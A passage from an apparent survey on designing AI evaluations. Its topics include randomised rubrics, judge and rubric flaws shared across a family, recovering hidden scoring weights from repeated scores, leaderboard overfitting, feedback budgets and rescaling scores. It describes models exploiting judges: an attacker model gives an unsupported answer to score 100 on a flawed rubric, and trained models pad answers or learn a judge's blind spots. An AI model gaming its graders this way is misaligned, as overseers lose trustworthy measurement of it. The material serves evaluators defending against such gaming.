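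*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates the rubric writer within every training step. The writer produces several rubrics for each question, and the model's reward is its average score across them. To keep the rubrics from drifting, part of the writer's reward depends on staying close to existing rubrics. Models trained this way outperformed models trained on fixed rubrics, but DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the judge in both training and testing. If the models had learned to exploit that judge, their test scores might have risen without real improvement. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing on questions with known answers. Its rubrics change with the agent during training and grade each step of the agent's work. Agents trained this way gave exactly correct answers more often than those trained with the other methods tested.

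Developers have a harder time preparing for a rubric written in response to the model under test than for one from a published list. Such rubrics also make scores harder to compare, as does drawing a separate rubric for each developer.

### Flaws that the whole family shares

A random draw can weaken an exploit only if the exploit works on some scoring functions in the family and not on others. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly criticises Rubric Dropout for leaving the rubric's defects unrepaired, and proposes fixing them before training starts.

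Mahmoud and colleagues give an example of such a defect. They took the medical model trained against the stronger judge and had the three panel members compare its answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. In the rubrics they analysed, about 90% of the weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Most random subsets of such a rubric would have the same imbalance, so dropout would still reward padding.

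Writing a new rubric each time doesn't necessarily help either. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. A rubric by Claude Sonnet awarded 20 of its 100 points for the answer "0.0%". An attacking model that could read the rubric gave that answer and scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence was insufficient scored 36.

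The attacker's unsupported answer beat or matched the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 such questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. Qin and colleagues then had three of the models write several rubrics for each of 45 questions that had already proved difficult. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rubrics, the attacker could exploit some but not others on 27 of the 45 questions. This happened on only 7 questions with Sonnet 4.6, and the reported totals imply that all three of its rubrics failed on at least 32. Choosing randomly among Sonnet's rubrics would therefore have given little protection on these questions, even if the attacker had not known which rubric would count.

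The average exploitation rates in this repeat test were between 63% and 82%, but they depend on which model checks whether an answer is unsupported. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, three checking models gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. Rubrics written from a list of the claims that the evidence did and did not support had no failures on the same 45 questions, which suggests that repairing the criteria can prevent exploitation that redrawing them cannot.

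Judges can share flaws too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They received a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". One judge accepted an answer only if it assigned a probability above 98% that the answer was correct. It assigned 96% to Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer. It also rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training with this judge, Llama 3.1 8B was tested on new questions and refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it could name before, though it still answered questions about present-day capitals.

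Replacing the single judge with a majority vote of five did not solve the problem. The two models still refused to answer questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, because the judges doubted the same answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. When answers were rejected at random instead, the models refused equally often overall, but they refused questions about only 19% and 50% of these capitals. The loss was not visible in overall accuracy and refusal rates.

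Errors about single answers did much less harm. On the training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept wrong answers from the model trained with it, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Stylistic habits did carry over. In all eight runs that tested this, training with a judge that rewarded long answers led the model to write longer answers to new questions. New questions can therefore expose a model that has learned a judge's isolated mistakes, but a model that has learned to write at length will keep its advantage with any judge that rewards length.

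Yue and Vance advise developers to check a judge before training by giving it answers known to be right and counting how many it rejects for each kind of question. An evaluator could check the full set of judges and rubrics the same way, using bad answers as well as good ones. If they all fail on the same answers, the evaluator needs to repair them or find one that fails on different answers. Adding more with the same failures would not make choosing among them at random safer.

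## What do repeated scores reveal?

A developer that has several models scored can learn something from each score about the evaluator's hidden scoring function or answer key. The scoring function may consist of only a few numbers, such as five weights and a pass mark, so a few scores can be enough to work it out. The answer key may have thousands of entries, which repeated scoring usually reveals gradually. A safeguard that slows the leakage of answers may do almost nothing to protect the weights.

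### Five results for five weights

Suppose the evaluator marks each model on five behaviours and publishes the five sub-scores, but combines them with fixed weights that it keeps secret:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅.

The developer knows the total and the sub-scores, so each scored model gives it one equation with the five weights as unknowns. Five models give five equations, which have exactly one solution if the results are independent, meaning that no model's sub-scores are a weighted sum of the other models' sub-scores. For example, a model with exactly half of another's sub-score on every behaviour would add no new information. If the developer also knows that the weights add up to 1, it needs only four results.

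With three behaviours and weights that add up to 1, two results are enough. The two models in the first worked example had totals of 81 and 75.5. If a, b and c are the weights on honesty, refusal and avoidance of sabotage, then

90a + 80b + 60c = 81, 70a + 75b + 90c = 75.5, and a + b + c = 1.

The only solution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are the weights the evaluator used. A developer could also find a weight directly by submitting two versions of a model that differ only in honesty. If one scores 10 points higher on honesty and 5 points higher in total, the weight on honesty is 0.5.

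*Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading with rubrics, did this calculation on real marks. Teaching assistants had graded students' answers to four questions, and the data recorded each answer's total and which criteria it met, but not how many points each criterion was worth. The researchers removed the assistants' manual adjustments and found the weights that best predicted the totals. On three of the questions, the fitted weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the totals and clustered around 1 and 2 points. On the fourth, they explained only 54%, partly because the assistants had given 13 students full marks without ticking any of the criteria.

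The method works only when the total is a weighted sum, as the fourth question shows. It fails when a grader overrides the sum or the score is the lowest of several marks. The developer also needs to know the sub-scores. If the evaluator publishes only totals and hides its judge, the developer must mark its own models, and its marks may differ from the hidden judge's. If the criteria are secret too, the developer can list 20 plausible ones and solve for their weights, but this takes at least 20 results instead of five. Criteria that are not in the real rubric should get weights near zero, but any real criterion missing from the list will distort the other weights.

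### Rounding, noise and fresh draws

If the evaluator rounds the totals, the developer needs larger differences between versions to estimate a weight precisely. Rounding to whole numbers changes each total by at most half a point, and the difference between two totals by at most one point. If two versions differ only on honesty, by 10 points, the developer can work out honesty's weight to within 0.1. With a 40-point difference, the developer can work it out to within 0.025.

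With noisy scores, the developer needs more results to estimate a weight. Suppose the judge's inconsistency adds a random error to each total, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single comparison between versions 10 points apart on honesty estimates honesty's weight with a standard error of 0.28, which is too large to be useful. Averaging 100 such comparisons reduces the standard error to 0.028. The evaluator can block the simplest kind of averaging by storing a model's first score and returning it whenever somebody resubmits that model, but a developer can get around this by submitting slightly different versions.

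Drawing new weights for every submission has a similar effect. A single total may be misleading, but a model's average total over many draws approaches its expected score. A developer who solves the equations with these averages gets the mean weights (0.35, 0.3 and 0.35 in the coin-toss example), which are all they need to maximise the model's average score.

A developer can learn more from the separate totals than from their average. Without noise, model A would always get either 81 or 72 in the coin-toss example, and model B either 75.5 or 81.5. If 81 goes with 75.5 and 72 with 81.5, the equations give the two real sets of weights. The other pairing would require negative weights, so the developer can rule it out and recover the whole scoring family. With many candidates or a noisy judge, the totals become hard to tell apart, and the developer may learn little beyond the mean weights and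 how much they vary. If the scoring family is public, the evaluator loses nothing in either case.

Repeated scores can also reveal a language-model judge's habits, though these are harder to write as an equation. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) found in *Turning Bias into Bugs* that 25 interactions could be enough to get a judge to give higher marks for the same content, and that different judges had different weaknesses. Much of what a developer learns about one judge may therefore be of little use against another. An evaluator that hides its judge also has reason not to return a separate mark for every answer, because a single report on a 500-question test would then give the developer 500 examples of how the judge marks.

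### Overfitting to answers nobody has seen

Repeated scores can reveal information about the test answers even when the scoring rule is public and the developer never sees the answers. Adaptive overfitting happens when a developer uses earlier scores to choose its next submission, which then comes to fit the chance features of one particular test set.

Blum and Hardt (2015) illustrate this in *The Ladder* with a developer who knows nothing about the answers. Suppose a test has 10,000 hidden labels, each equally likely to be yes or no, and is scored by the share correct. The developer submits 400 lists of random guesses. Each list scores about 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so around 200 score slightly above 50%. Those 200 average 50.4%.

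The developer builds a final list by taking a majority vote of those 200 lists on every label. On average, 100.8 of the 200 votes on a label are right, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. This small lead makes the majority right about 54.5% of the time. The lists that scored below 50% are useful too, because reversing all their answers turns them into lists that scored above 50%. The simulation code in Hardt (2017), *Climbing a shaky ladder*, includes these reversed lists, which raises the majority's accuracy to about 56%.

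| Final submission | Score on the leaderboard | Expected score on new data |
|---|---|---|
| The best of the 400 lists | 51.5% | 50% |
| Majority vote of the lists above 50% | 54.5% | 50% |
| Majority vote of all 400, with the low scorers reversed | 56.3% | 50% |
| The same vote with scores rounded to whole percentages, leaving out lists shown as 50% | 56.8% | 50% |

Coarse rounding doesn't help here, as the last row shows. About 127 of the 400 lists would still get a score of 49% or less, or 51% or more, and these lists are the most informative. The number of submissions matters much more. The false gain grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of submissions to labels, so 1,600 submissions would raise the score to about 62.5%. A developer who only picked its best list would gain far more slowly.

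A more detailed score can expose the answers. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2018) describes an example from a 2017 contest on cervical cancer screening, run by the competition platform Kaggle. Whitehill worked out all 512 hidden labels from fewer than 100 scores and ranked 4th of 848, then fell to 225th when the organisers scored the full test set.

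Few developers submit random guesses, but many do a milder version of the same thing by keeping only the changes that raise their score. The evidence from ordinary use is fairly reassuring. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites studies that collected fresh test data for image-recognition benchmarks. Absolute accuracy shifted on the new data, but the models' relative progress largely held up. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle contests that found little severe overfitting. One possible explanation comes from Blum and Hardt's proposal for a safer leaderboard.

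### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, gives the developer a new number only when a submission is clearly better than the best so far. It works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and starts with no record.
2. The developer submits a model, and the evaluator scores it privately on the hidden test.
3. If the score beats the record by more than the step, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest step, announces it and makes it the new record.
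4. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old record and says nothing about the new score.

If the record is 70% and the step is one point, a submission that scores 70.6% gets the reply "70%", and one that scores 71.3% gets "71%". A developer who submits random guesses soon stops learning anything, because each new record makes the next one less likely. With this step, no developer can set more than about 100 records. That limits the number of possible feedback histories, and so how far the submissions can adapt to the hidden answers.

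The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. For k submissions and n hidden labels, the error in that record is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

Under an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels. In the example with 10,000 labels, going from 400 to 1,600 submissions can double this error but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 3%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n), even if the developer fixes all its submissions in advance.

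The step is hard to choose in practice, so Blum and Hardt offer a version of the Ladder that sets it from the data. A submission must then beat the previous best score by more than the standard error of the difference between their scores. This would make little difference to honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt rescored the 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking was very close to the original, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant. They suggest that researchers who respond only to convincing improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to their own work, which would help explain why ordinary reuse of test data has done so little harm.

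The Ladder is weaker when the hidden test is small. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) study medical contests, where data may come from a few hundred patients. They point out that a developer who sets a new record learns that the latest change helped on the hidden data. The developer can keep that change, try many others on top of it and wait for the next record. In a simulation with 120 cases, split about equally between training, leaderboard and final test, none of the measurements had any real connection to the outcome. After ten rounds, the error on the leaderboard was about 0.4, although a model with no predictive power should have an error of about 1. The attack assumes unlimited submissions.

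One proposed way to limit what repeated scores reveal is to draw random samples from the hidden cases, with repetition, and announce the average score over those samples instead of the exact score. Using fewer samples gives more protection but makes the score less useful to honest contestants.

Hardt analysed a related mechanism, the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise both to the test for a new record and to the score that the evaluator announces. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its guaranteed error with n labels is of order n^(−0.4), compared with n^(−1/3) for the original Ladder. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many labels instead of 8 times as many. Hardt also proved that no mechanism can beat the original rate if it announces records close to the raw score, so some blurring is necessary for this improvement.

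A developer who already knows some of the answers can hold them back and add them gradually, so that its experiments keep setting records and it keeps getting feedback. In Hardt's simulations, noise about three times as large as the chance variation in a random list's score mostly defeated this strategy. With 10,000 labels, that noise would be about 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the theory requires but could still hide the difference between two leading models.

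These methods do little to protect a secret set of weights. The Ladder protects thousands of unknown answers by releasing only a few dozen numbers, but a developer that knows its sub-scores can estimate five weights from just five record scores, if the models that set them are suitably different. Rounding or noise only makes the estimate less precise.

### More criteria, more records

The Ladder is designed for a single ranking, but users of AI models may want to weight the criteria differently. A submission that is mediocre overall can set a record for a user who cares mainly about one criterion. Allouah and Duchi study how much more information leaks when a submission can be the best under many different weightings.

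In this model, the evaluator scores every submission on d criteria, and after each one a user asks for the best score so far under some set of weights. The hidden test must be large enough to keep all these answers accurate over k submissions. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows only with log k. Once d is more than some constant times log k, the required size grows with √k, which is no better than reporting every score in full. Going from 400 to 40,000 submissions multiplies log k by about 1.8 and √k by 10.

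The Frontier Ladder extends the Ladder to evaluations with several criteria that users can weight differently. It stores a submission's sub-scores, with noise added, only if the submission would set a clear record under at least one set of weights that users are allowed to request. The number of possible records can grow exponentially with the number of criteria if users may choose any weights, but grows only in proportion to it if they can compare models on just one criterion at a time. An evaluator can therefore reduce leakage by limiting the comparisons it supports, though some users will then be unable to make the comparison they need.

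To test the danger on real data, Allouah and Duchi used archived results from four benchmarks for language models. Each submission was a router that used a random rule to send each question to one of two existing models. They submitted 2,048 routers on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, then combined the promising ones by majority vote, much as in the example with random guesses. They tested two forms of feedback. The first gave a submission's total score only if it set a record. The second gave its score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one.

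| Benchmark | False winners with totals only | False winners with task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on questions held back until the end. No router came first on the held-back questions in any trial. Requiring larger improvements before giving feedback made false winners less common. On HELM Capabilities, a minimum improvement of half a percentage point reduced them to 8.4% with totals and 66.8% with task scores. Larger thresholds also hide real improvements, so they cannot solve the problem alone.

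These were deliberate attacks with far more submissions than most developers make, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Their theory also concerns the worst case, in which the sequence of weights suits the attacker, so it doesn't show how much information would leak if an evaluator drew the weights at random. Still, an evaluator who redraws the weights for each submission has reason not to rely on the Ladder's original guarantee, because each new set of weights allows a new set of records.

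### How much to put in the report

One way to compare forms of report is by the maximum number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, that each could reveal. The figures in the table are for five hidden weights, whole-number marks from 0 to 100 and 20 models.

| Report after each submission | Upper limit, in bits | What the developer can learn about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Five sub-scores and the total | 40 | All five weights from five independent results, apart from rounding |
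| The total | 6.7 | The same, if it can estimate the sub-scores itself |
| A rank | 4.3 | Limits on the weights, from comparisons with rivals whose sub-scores it knows |
| Pass or fail | 1 | Whether the weighted sum reaches the mark |
| Nothing until the end | 0 | Nothing until the final report |

Sub-scores leak the most information because they show how the hidden judge marked each behaviour. They are also the most useful to an honest developer, who can see, for example, that its model is weak on refusals and work on that. An evaluator who gives only a total can partly make up for the missing detail by releasing practice material, as MLCommons does for AILuminate.

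Even without scores, ranks can reveal information about the weights. If the developer in the worked example knows that refusal has a weight of 0.3 and learns that model A ranks above model B, it can infer that avoidance of sabotage has a weight below 0.31. Further comparisons narrow the range. Allouah and Duchi prove that, with enough criteria, just naming an approximately best model under each set of weights can require as large a hidden test, up to a constant factor, as giving its score.

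Pass-or-fail results still leak information about the scoring, but slowly. A developer who could adjust a model's total in small steps would need at most seven verdicts to find a hidden pass mark on a 100-point scale, because each verdict halves the remaining range. Real models are hard to adjust so precisely, which makes the search slower. The evaluator can also limit the number of attempts, and a limit of two or three burdens a developer less when only a verdict is at stake and the developer expects to pass.

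Holding back all results until the end prevents a developer from adapting to them during the round. Kaggle compromises by calculating a live score from one part of the test and a final score from another. The live score can still mislead contestants. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, in a recent Kaggle contest, the author's best submission on the final data scored 0.860 there but only 0.844 on the live leaderboard, while the submission with the best live score, 0.856, was among the author's worst on the final data. Gaps this small may be chance, but anyone choosing by the live score would have discarded the better model.

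Telling developers nothing also has a drawback. In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) discuss how to run a contest on mapping damage after disasters. They argue that when both the images and the answers are secret, users can have high confidence in the results, but developers have little because they don't know what their method was run on. They add that even a hidden set gradually loses its value if the evaluator returns a score after every submission, and give ARC Prize as an example.

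### Ten thousand scores on a hundred puzzles

ARC Prize is a contest in which programs solve visual puzzles by inferring a rule from a few examples. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the contest's private test had stayed the same since 2019 and had only 100 puzzles. Four competitions had used it for live leaderboards, and contestants had received on the order of 10,000 scores. That figure is rough, since the 2024 contest alone had 17,789 entries, though some may not have produced a score.

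Each score revealed little, since a count of solved puzzles between 0 and 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information. Over thousands of attempts, however, contestants could keep the methods that happened to suit those 100 puzzles without seeing any of them. Chollet and colleagues call this a significant risk of overfitting, but they do not estimate how much of the rise in the top score, from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, came from it.

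They proposed separate, larger sets for live and final scores, and ARC Prize (2025) used separate sets the following year. The live leaderboard used a "semi-private" set, and contestants received their score on the private set once, after the contest closed. Teams had to publish their solutions before they saw that score, so they could not use it to revise their submissions. The new sets were only slightly larger than before, at 120 puzzles each. The contest drew 15,154 entries, but their live scores no longer came from the puzzles that decided the prizes.

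The separation did not stop another kind of overfitting. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the contest's usual numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the contest nor colours. They take this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. If the public and private puzzles are similar enough, training on the public ones can prepare a model for the private ones without any scores on them. Chollet and colleagues could not say how large the effect was or whether any developer intended it.

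ARC Prize now tells AI companies not to use its tests as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of feedback. It tests their models on the semi-private set, requires them not to keep the data, and watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles. A narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked, but it could also appear when models can solve nearly everything in both sets. Because it expects some leakage anyway, ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

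## How often must the scoring function change?

Evaluators should decide when to change a secret scoring function by how much feedback they have released, because developers can use that feedback to work out the function. A yearly schedule like ARC Prize's is easy to announce but doesn't account for the amount of feedback. Suppose two evaluators publish sub-scores and combine them using five secret weights that add up to 1, so that developers can work out the weights from four total scores. If one evaluator releases a single total every three months, developers need about a year to collect all four. If the other runs a weekly leaderboard for ten developers, it may reveal the weights in its first week.

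### What developers learn from repeated draws

Truong and colleagues extend their one-shot game to many rounds. In each round the developer submits a model, and the evaluator draws k tasks at random, averages the model's results on them and reveals both the score and the tasks. As before, a task can be any way of scoring a model. The developer starts with a belief about which tasks the evaluator tends to draw and updates it after every round. After m revealed tasks,

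belief = m/(m + |F|) × share of past draws + |F|/(m + |F|) × first belief,

where |F| is the number of tasks that matter to society. The formula assumes that the developer holds its first belief as firmly as if it had already seen |F| tasks. With 400 tasks in all and ten revealed per round, half of the belief rests on past draws after 40 rounds.

If the first belief matched society's priorities, the loss to society is at most

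4B × m/(m + |F|),

where B is again the largest difference between any two models' scores on one task. The bound is loose. Once m passes a third of |F|, it exceeds B, which is the most that society could lose anyway. But it depends only on how many tasks the evaluator has revealed, so four tasks a week for a year count the same as 208 tasks in a day.

In the earlier example with four equally important behaviours, the evaluator can test only behaviours 1 and 2 and draws them equally often, while the developer at first expects all four.

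| Tasks revealed | Developer's odds for behaviours 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Average score over all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 37.5% / 37.5% / 12.5% / 12.5% | 0.45 |
| 12 | 44% / 44% / 6% / 6% | 0.40 |
| 36 | 47.5% / 47.5% / 2.5% / 2.5% | 0.37 |

Writing new questions every week would not help here, because the developer has learned to expect questions about behaviours 1 and 2, and the new ones would still be about those. Drawing new judges would not help either if they all shared the same bias.

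### Correcting what the evaluator draws from

Suppose that after those 36 tasks the evaluator learns to test all four behaviours and draws them equally often. After another 36 tasks, the developer's odds are 37%, 37%, 13% and 13%, and the average score is back up to 0.45. The recovery is slow because this developer gives old draws as much weight as new ones. Announcing the change would speed up the recovery.

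In Truong and colleagues' model of correction, the evaluator finds one neglected task per round, and the most neglected tasks are the most likely to be found. It then moves a share ρ of its sampling weight to that task and similar ones. The original bias is multiplied by 1 − ρ each round, so with ρ at 0.1, about a tenth remains after 22 rounds. They conclude that correction can restore the developer's incentives in the long run. However, their bound on the loss includes a remainder that vanishes only if each correction covers a very broad range of tasks. In their simulation to check the bound, the remainder was about 0.4 on a scale where the worst loss is 1, although the simulated loss stayed below the bound.

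The evaluator needs outside information to find gaps in its evaluation. Truong and colleagues suggest user reports, audits of coverage and checks on whether the ranking depends on which tasks are included. Users can report only the failures they notice, which may not include subtle sabotage. Corrections can also be slow. HELM, a large collection of language-model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

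To test the theory, Truong and colleagues extended the one-shot MMLU-Pro simulation to 200 rounds, with the same gaps in the evaluator's starting knowledge. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With correction, the loss peaked and then fell, and faster correction left a smaller loss. The loss was worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected slowly, which they say is the situation of many existing benchmarks. The total loss over the 200 rounds ranged from under 0.09 to over 7.8. Only the tasks' skill profiles came from real data; the developer and the evaluator were simulated.

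### How many tasks to reveal in a round

Revealing fewer tasks slows the developer's learning but makes the score noisier. If a model's results vary across tasks with standard deviation σ, the average of k results has a variance of about σ²/k. Correction makes old observations out of date, so the developer's useful evidence levels off at about k/ρ tasks. Truong and colleagues add the two costs together:

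cost = σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k).

If ρ|F| is greater than σ², the cost is lowest at

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

With σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and |F| = 400, ρ|F| is 40 and k* is 20 / (6.32 − 0.5), or about 3.4 tasks a round. The loss is 0.27 with one task a round, 0.15 with three or four, and 0.35 with twenty.

But a score based on three such tasks has a standard error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is too noisy to separate most models. The formula gives such a low number because it adds a variance, measured in squared points, to a loss measured in points. If the evaluator marks out of 100 instead of 1, the variance grows 10,000-fold but the loss only 100-fold, and the formula gives about 151 tasks. Before using the formula, an evaluator would have to decide how much harm to society to accept for a given reduction in noise. The formula also omits the factor of 4B from the earlier bound. Restoring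 it, with B equal to 1, lowers the answer from 3.4 tasks to 1.6.

Truong and colleagues compared the formula with their simulation at two correction rates. For ρ = 0.01, the formula gave 9.7 tasks and the simulated optimum was 3. For ρ = 0.1, the formula gave 11.5 and the simulated optimum was 34, though a wide range of values did nearly as well. They set σ to √2 in both comparisons, even though scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The formula's exact values are therefore a poor guide. In both the formula and the simulation, however, an evaluator who corrects its gaps faster can reveal more.

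### Setting a feedback budget

A feedback budget limits how much feedback the evaluator will release before it replaces the scoring function. The right unit for measuring this budget depends on what is secret.

| What the evaluator hides | What uses up the budget | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Five fixed weights that add up to 1, with sub-scores published | Each independent total | 3 totals, since a fourth reveals the weights |
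| Which of 400 tasks it tends to draw | Each drawn task that it reveals | 44 tasks, which keeps past draws to 10% of the developer's belief |
| The habits of a language-model judge | Each verdict that a developer can match to an answer | Fewer than 25 verdicts |

The limit of 44 comes from setting m/(m + 400) to 0.1. An evaluator who reveals four tasks a round would reach it after 11 rounds, which is 11 weeks for a weekly leaderboard and nearly three years for a quarterly one. If the evaluator releases only totals, without naming the tasks, developers learn more slowly and the limit can be higher. The limit of 25 reflects the earlier finding that 25 interactions can be enough to exploit a judge. That limit would rule out almost any detailed report on individual answers.

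Public results count against the budget for every developer. Private results are harder to count because companies can share them or hire each other's staff. If twenty developers each receive two private totals, a cautious evaluator would therefore count all 40. The evaluator should also restart the count only when the new scoring function differs substantially from the old one. If a developer has worked out that the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, changing them to 0.49, 0.31 and 0.2 makes that knowledge only slightly less useful.

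An evaluator who draws scoring functions at random from a public family has no secret that could leak, so they don't need this kind of budget. They need to change the family when developers find a way to raise the average score across it without improving their models.

### Signs that a scoring function is spent

A budget depends on guesses about how fast developers learn, so the evaluator also needs a way to detect when they learn faster than expected. It can score the same responses with both the current scoring function and a reserve one, which uses a different judge and rubric and whose scores are never released.

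| | Score from the scoring function in use | Score from the reserve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Round 4 | 78 | 73 | 5 |
| Round 8 | 88 | 74 | 14 |

The gap of 4 in the first round may only mean that the reserve is stricter. If each gap has a standard error of 2 points, the rise from 4 to 5 could easily be chance, but the rise from 4 to 14 is 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. After a rise that large, the evaluator should have people read a sample of the responses, since the gap can also widen if the reserve gives very good models nearly the same score. A steady gap is weaker evidence that there is no gaming, because judges often share blind spots and a trick that exploits a shared one would raise both scores.

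Another possible cause is a change in the judge, for example when the company that runs it updates the model. The evaluator can check by grading a fixed set of old responses again. If the marks differ, the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell the two causes apart, and creates test cases by deliberately altering a judge. In one case a smaller model replaces the judge, and in another the same model must give the lower of two adjacent marks when either could apply.

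Comparing developers helps too. If the gap widens for companies that have received many scores but not for newcomers, feedback is the likelier explanation.

After a leak, the evaluator should stop releasing scores immediately, even if the budget hasn't run out. It should switch to a replacement that it has already tested and mark every result since the probable date of the leak as doubtful. If it has kept the transcripts, it can regrade them with the replacement without running the models again, which it could not do if test questions had leaked. The replacement should also have a different origin from the leaked function, because a developer who has read one rubric can probably guess much of another that the same language model wrote from the same instructions.

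### Linking old scores to new ones

Every change to the scoring function means that scores from before and after it can't be compared directly. When Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, moved its Intelligence Index to version 4.0 in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. The same models scored lower because the new index was harder.

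Frequent changes also keep developers optimising for old rules. In the model of Shao and colleagues, when γ is 0.9, retired rules still have nearly half the weight seven rounds after a change.

When the scoring function changes, the evaluator can score some models under both versions and use these anchor models to work out how the two scales relate, which makes old and new scores comparable. This is easier with AI models than in school exams because, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, the same models can answer every part of a large test, which is rarely practical with human examinees.

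Suppose an evaluator scores five anchors both ways and fits a straight line:

new score = 1.1 × old score − 16.

| Anchor | Old score | New score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 29 | 28 |
| 2 | 50 | 37 | 39 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 70 | 63 | 61 |
| 5 | 80 | 71 | 72 |

A sixth model scored 65 under the old version, but its developer has withdrawn it and nobody kept its responses. Its new score, estimated from the line, is 55.5, with a 95% margin of about 6 points either way, so a current model that scores 60 on the new scale may be no better. For a withdrawn model that scored 95, the estimate is 88.5, and the margin grows to 9 points because none of the anchors scored that high. With 30 anchors spread over the same range, the margin at 65 would shrink to about 4 points. More anchors would hardly reduce it further, because the new scoring affects each model differently.

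New models are often beyond the anchors because they tend to be better than old ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which calibrates test items on a panel of reference models, warns that the items may measure a future model's ability poorly if it falls outside the panel's range. Its remedy is to generate new items near the limit of that model's ability and place them on the existing scale.

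Gaming can also distort the link. If developers had gamed the old scoring function until all five anchors scored 5 points too high, the line would adjust for their fall under the new version as if the new scale were stricter. Converting old scores with that line would then underrate a model whose old score was not inflated. The best anchors are models whose developers received little feedback from the old version.

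In practice, scores from old and new versions of a measure are often linked using only a few models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares two versions of a measure from METR, an evaluation group. The measure estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. The versions differed in their tasks rather than their judge, but the linking problem is the same. Seven models had results under both versions. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 1.21, so a model with twice another's time horizon under the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon under the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6). With seven models, Costa could reliably detect only slopes that differed from 1 by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take around 31 models with the same spread and noise, though choosing models from across the whole range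 of scores could reduce that number.

The result also depends on the scale. For six models that took both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 1.31 on plain percentages but 0.98 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. An analyst using logits could therefore report that the new test shifts every score by about the same amount, while one using percentages could report that it spreads the models out.

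### When no conversion is possible

A linear formula can convert old scores to new ones only if both versions of the scoring function rank models in the same order. In the first worked example, changing the weights lowered model A's score and raised model B's above it. No formula that preserves the order of the scores can reproduce that change, so the evaluator has to score the models again.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested what happens when an evaluator replaces a judge with the next version of the same model. They had three pairs of judges grade a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals, and found a different problem with each pair:

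- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations.
- Gemma 4 was 0.3 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on 48 anchor proposals but only 0.1 stricter on a larger set, where the difference could be chance.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Compared with its predecessor, it changed 59% of the selection when the top 30% of proposals were chosen.

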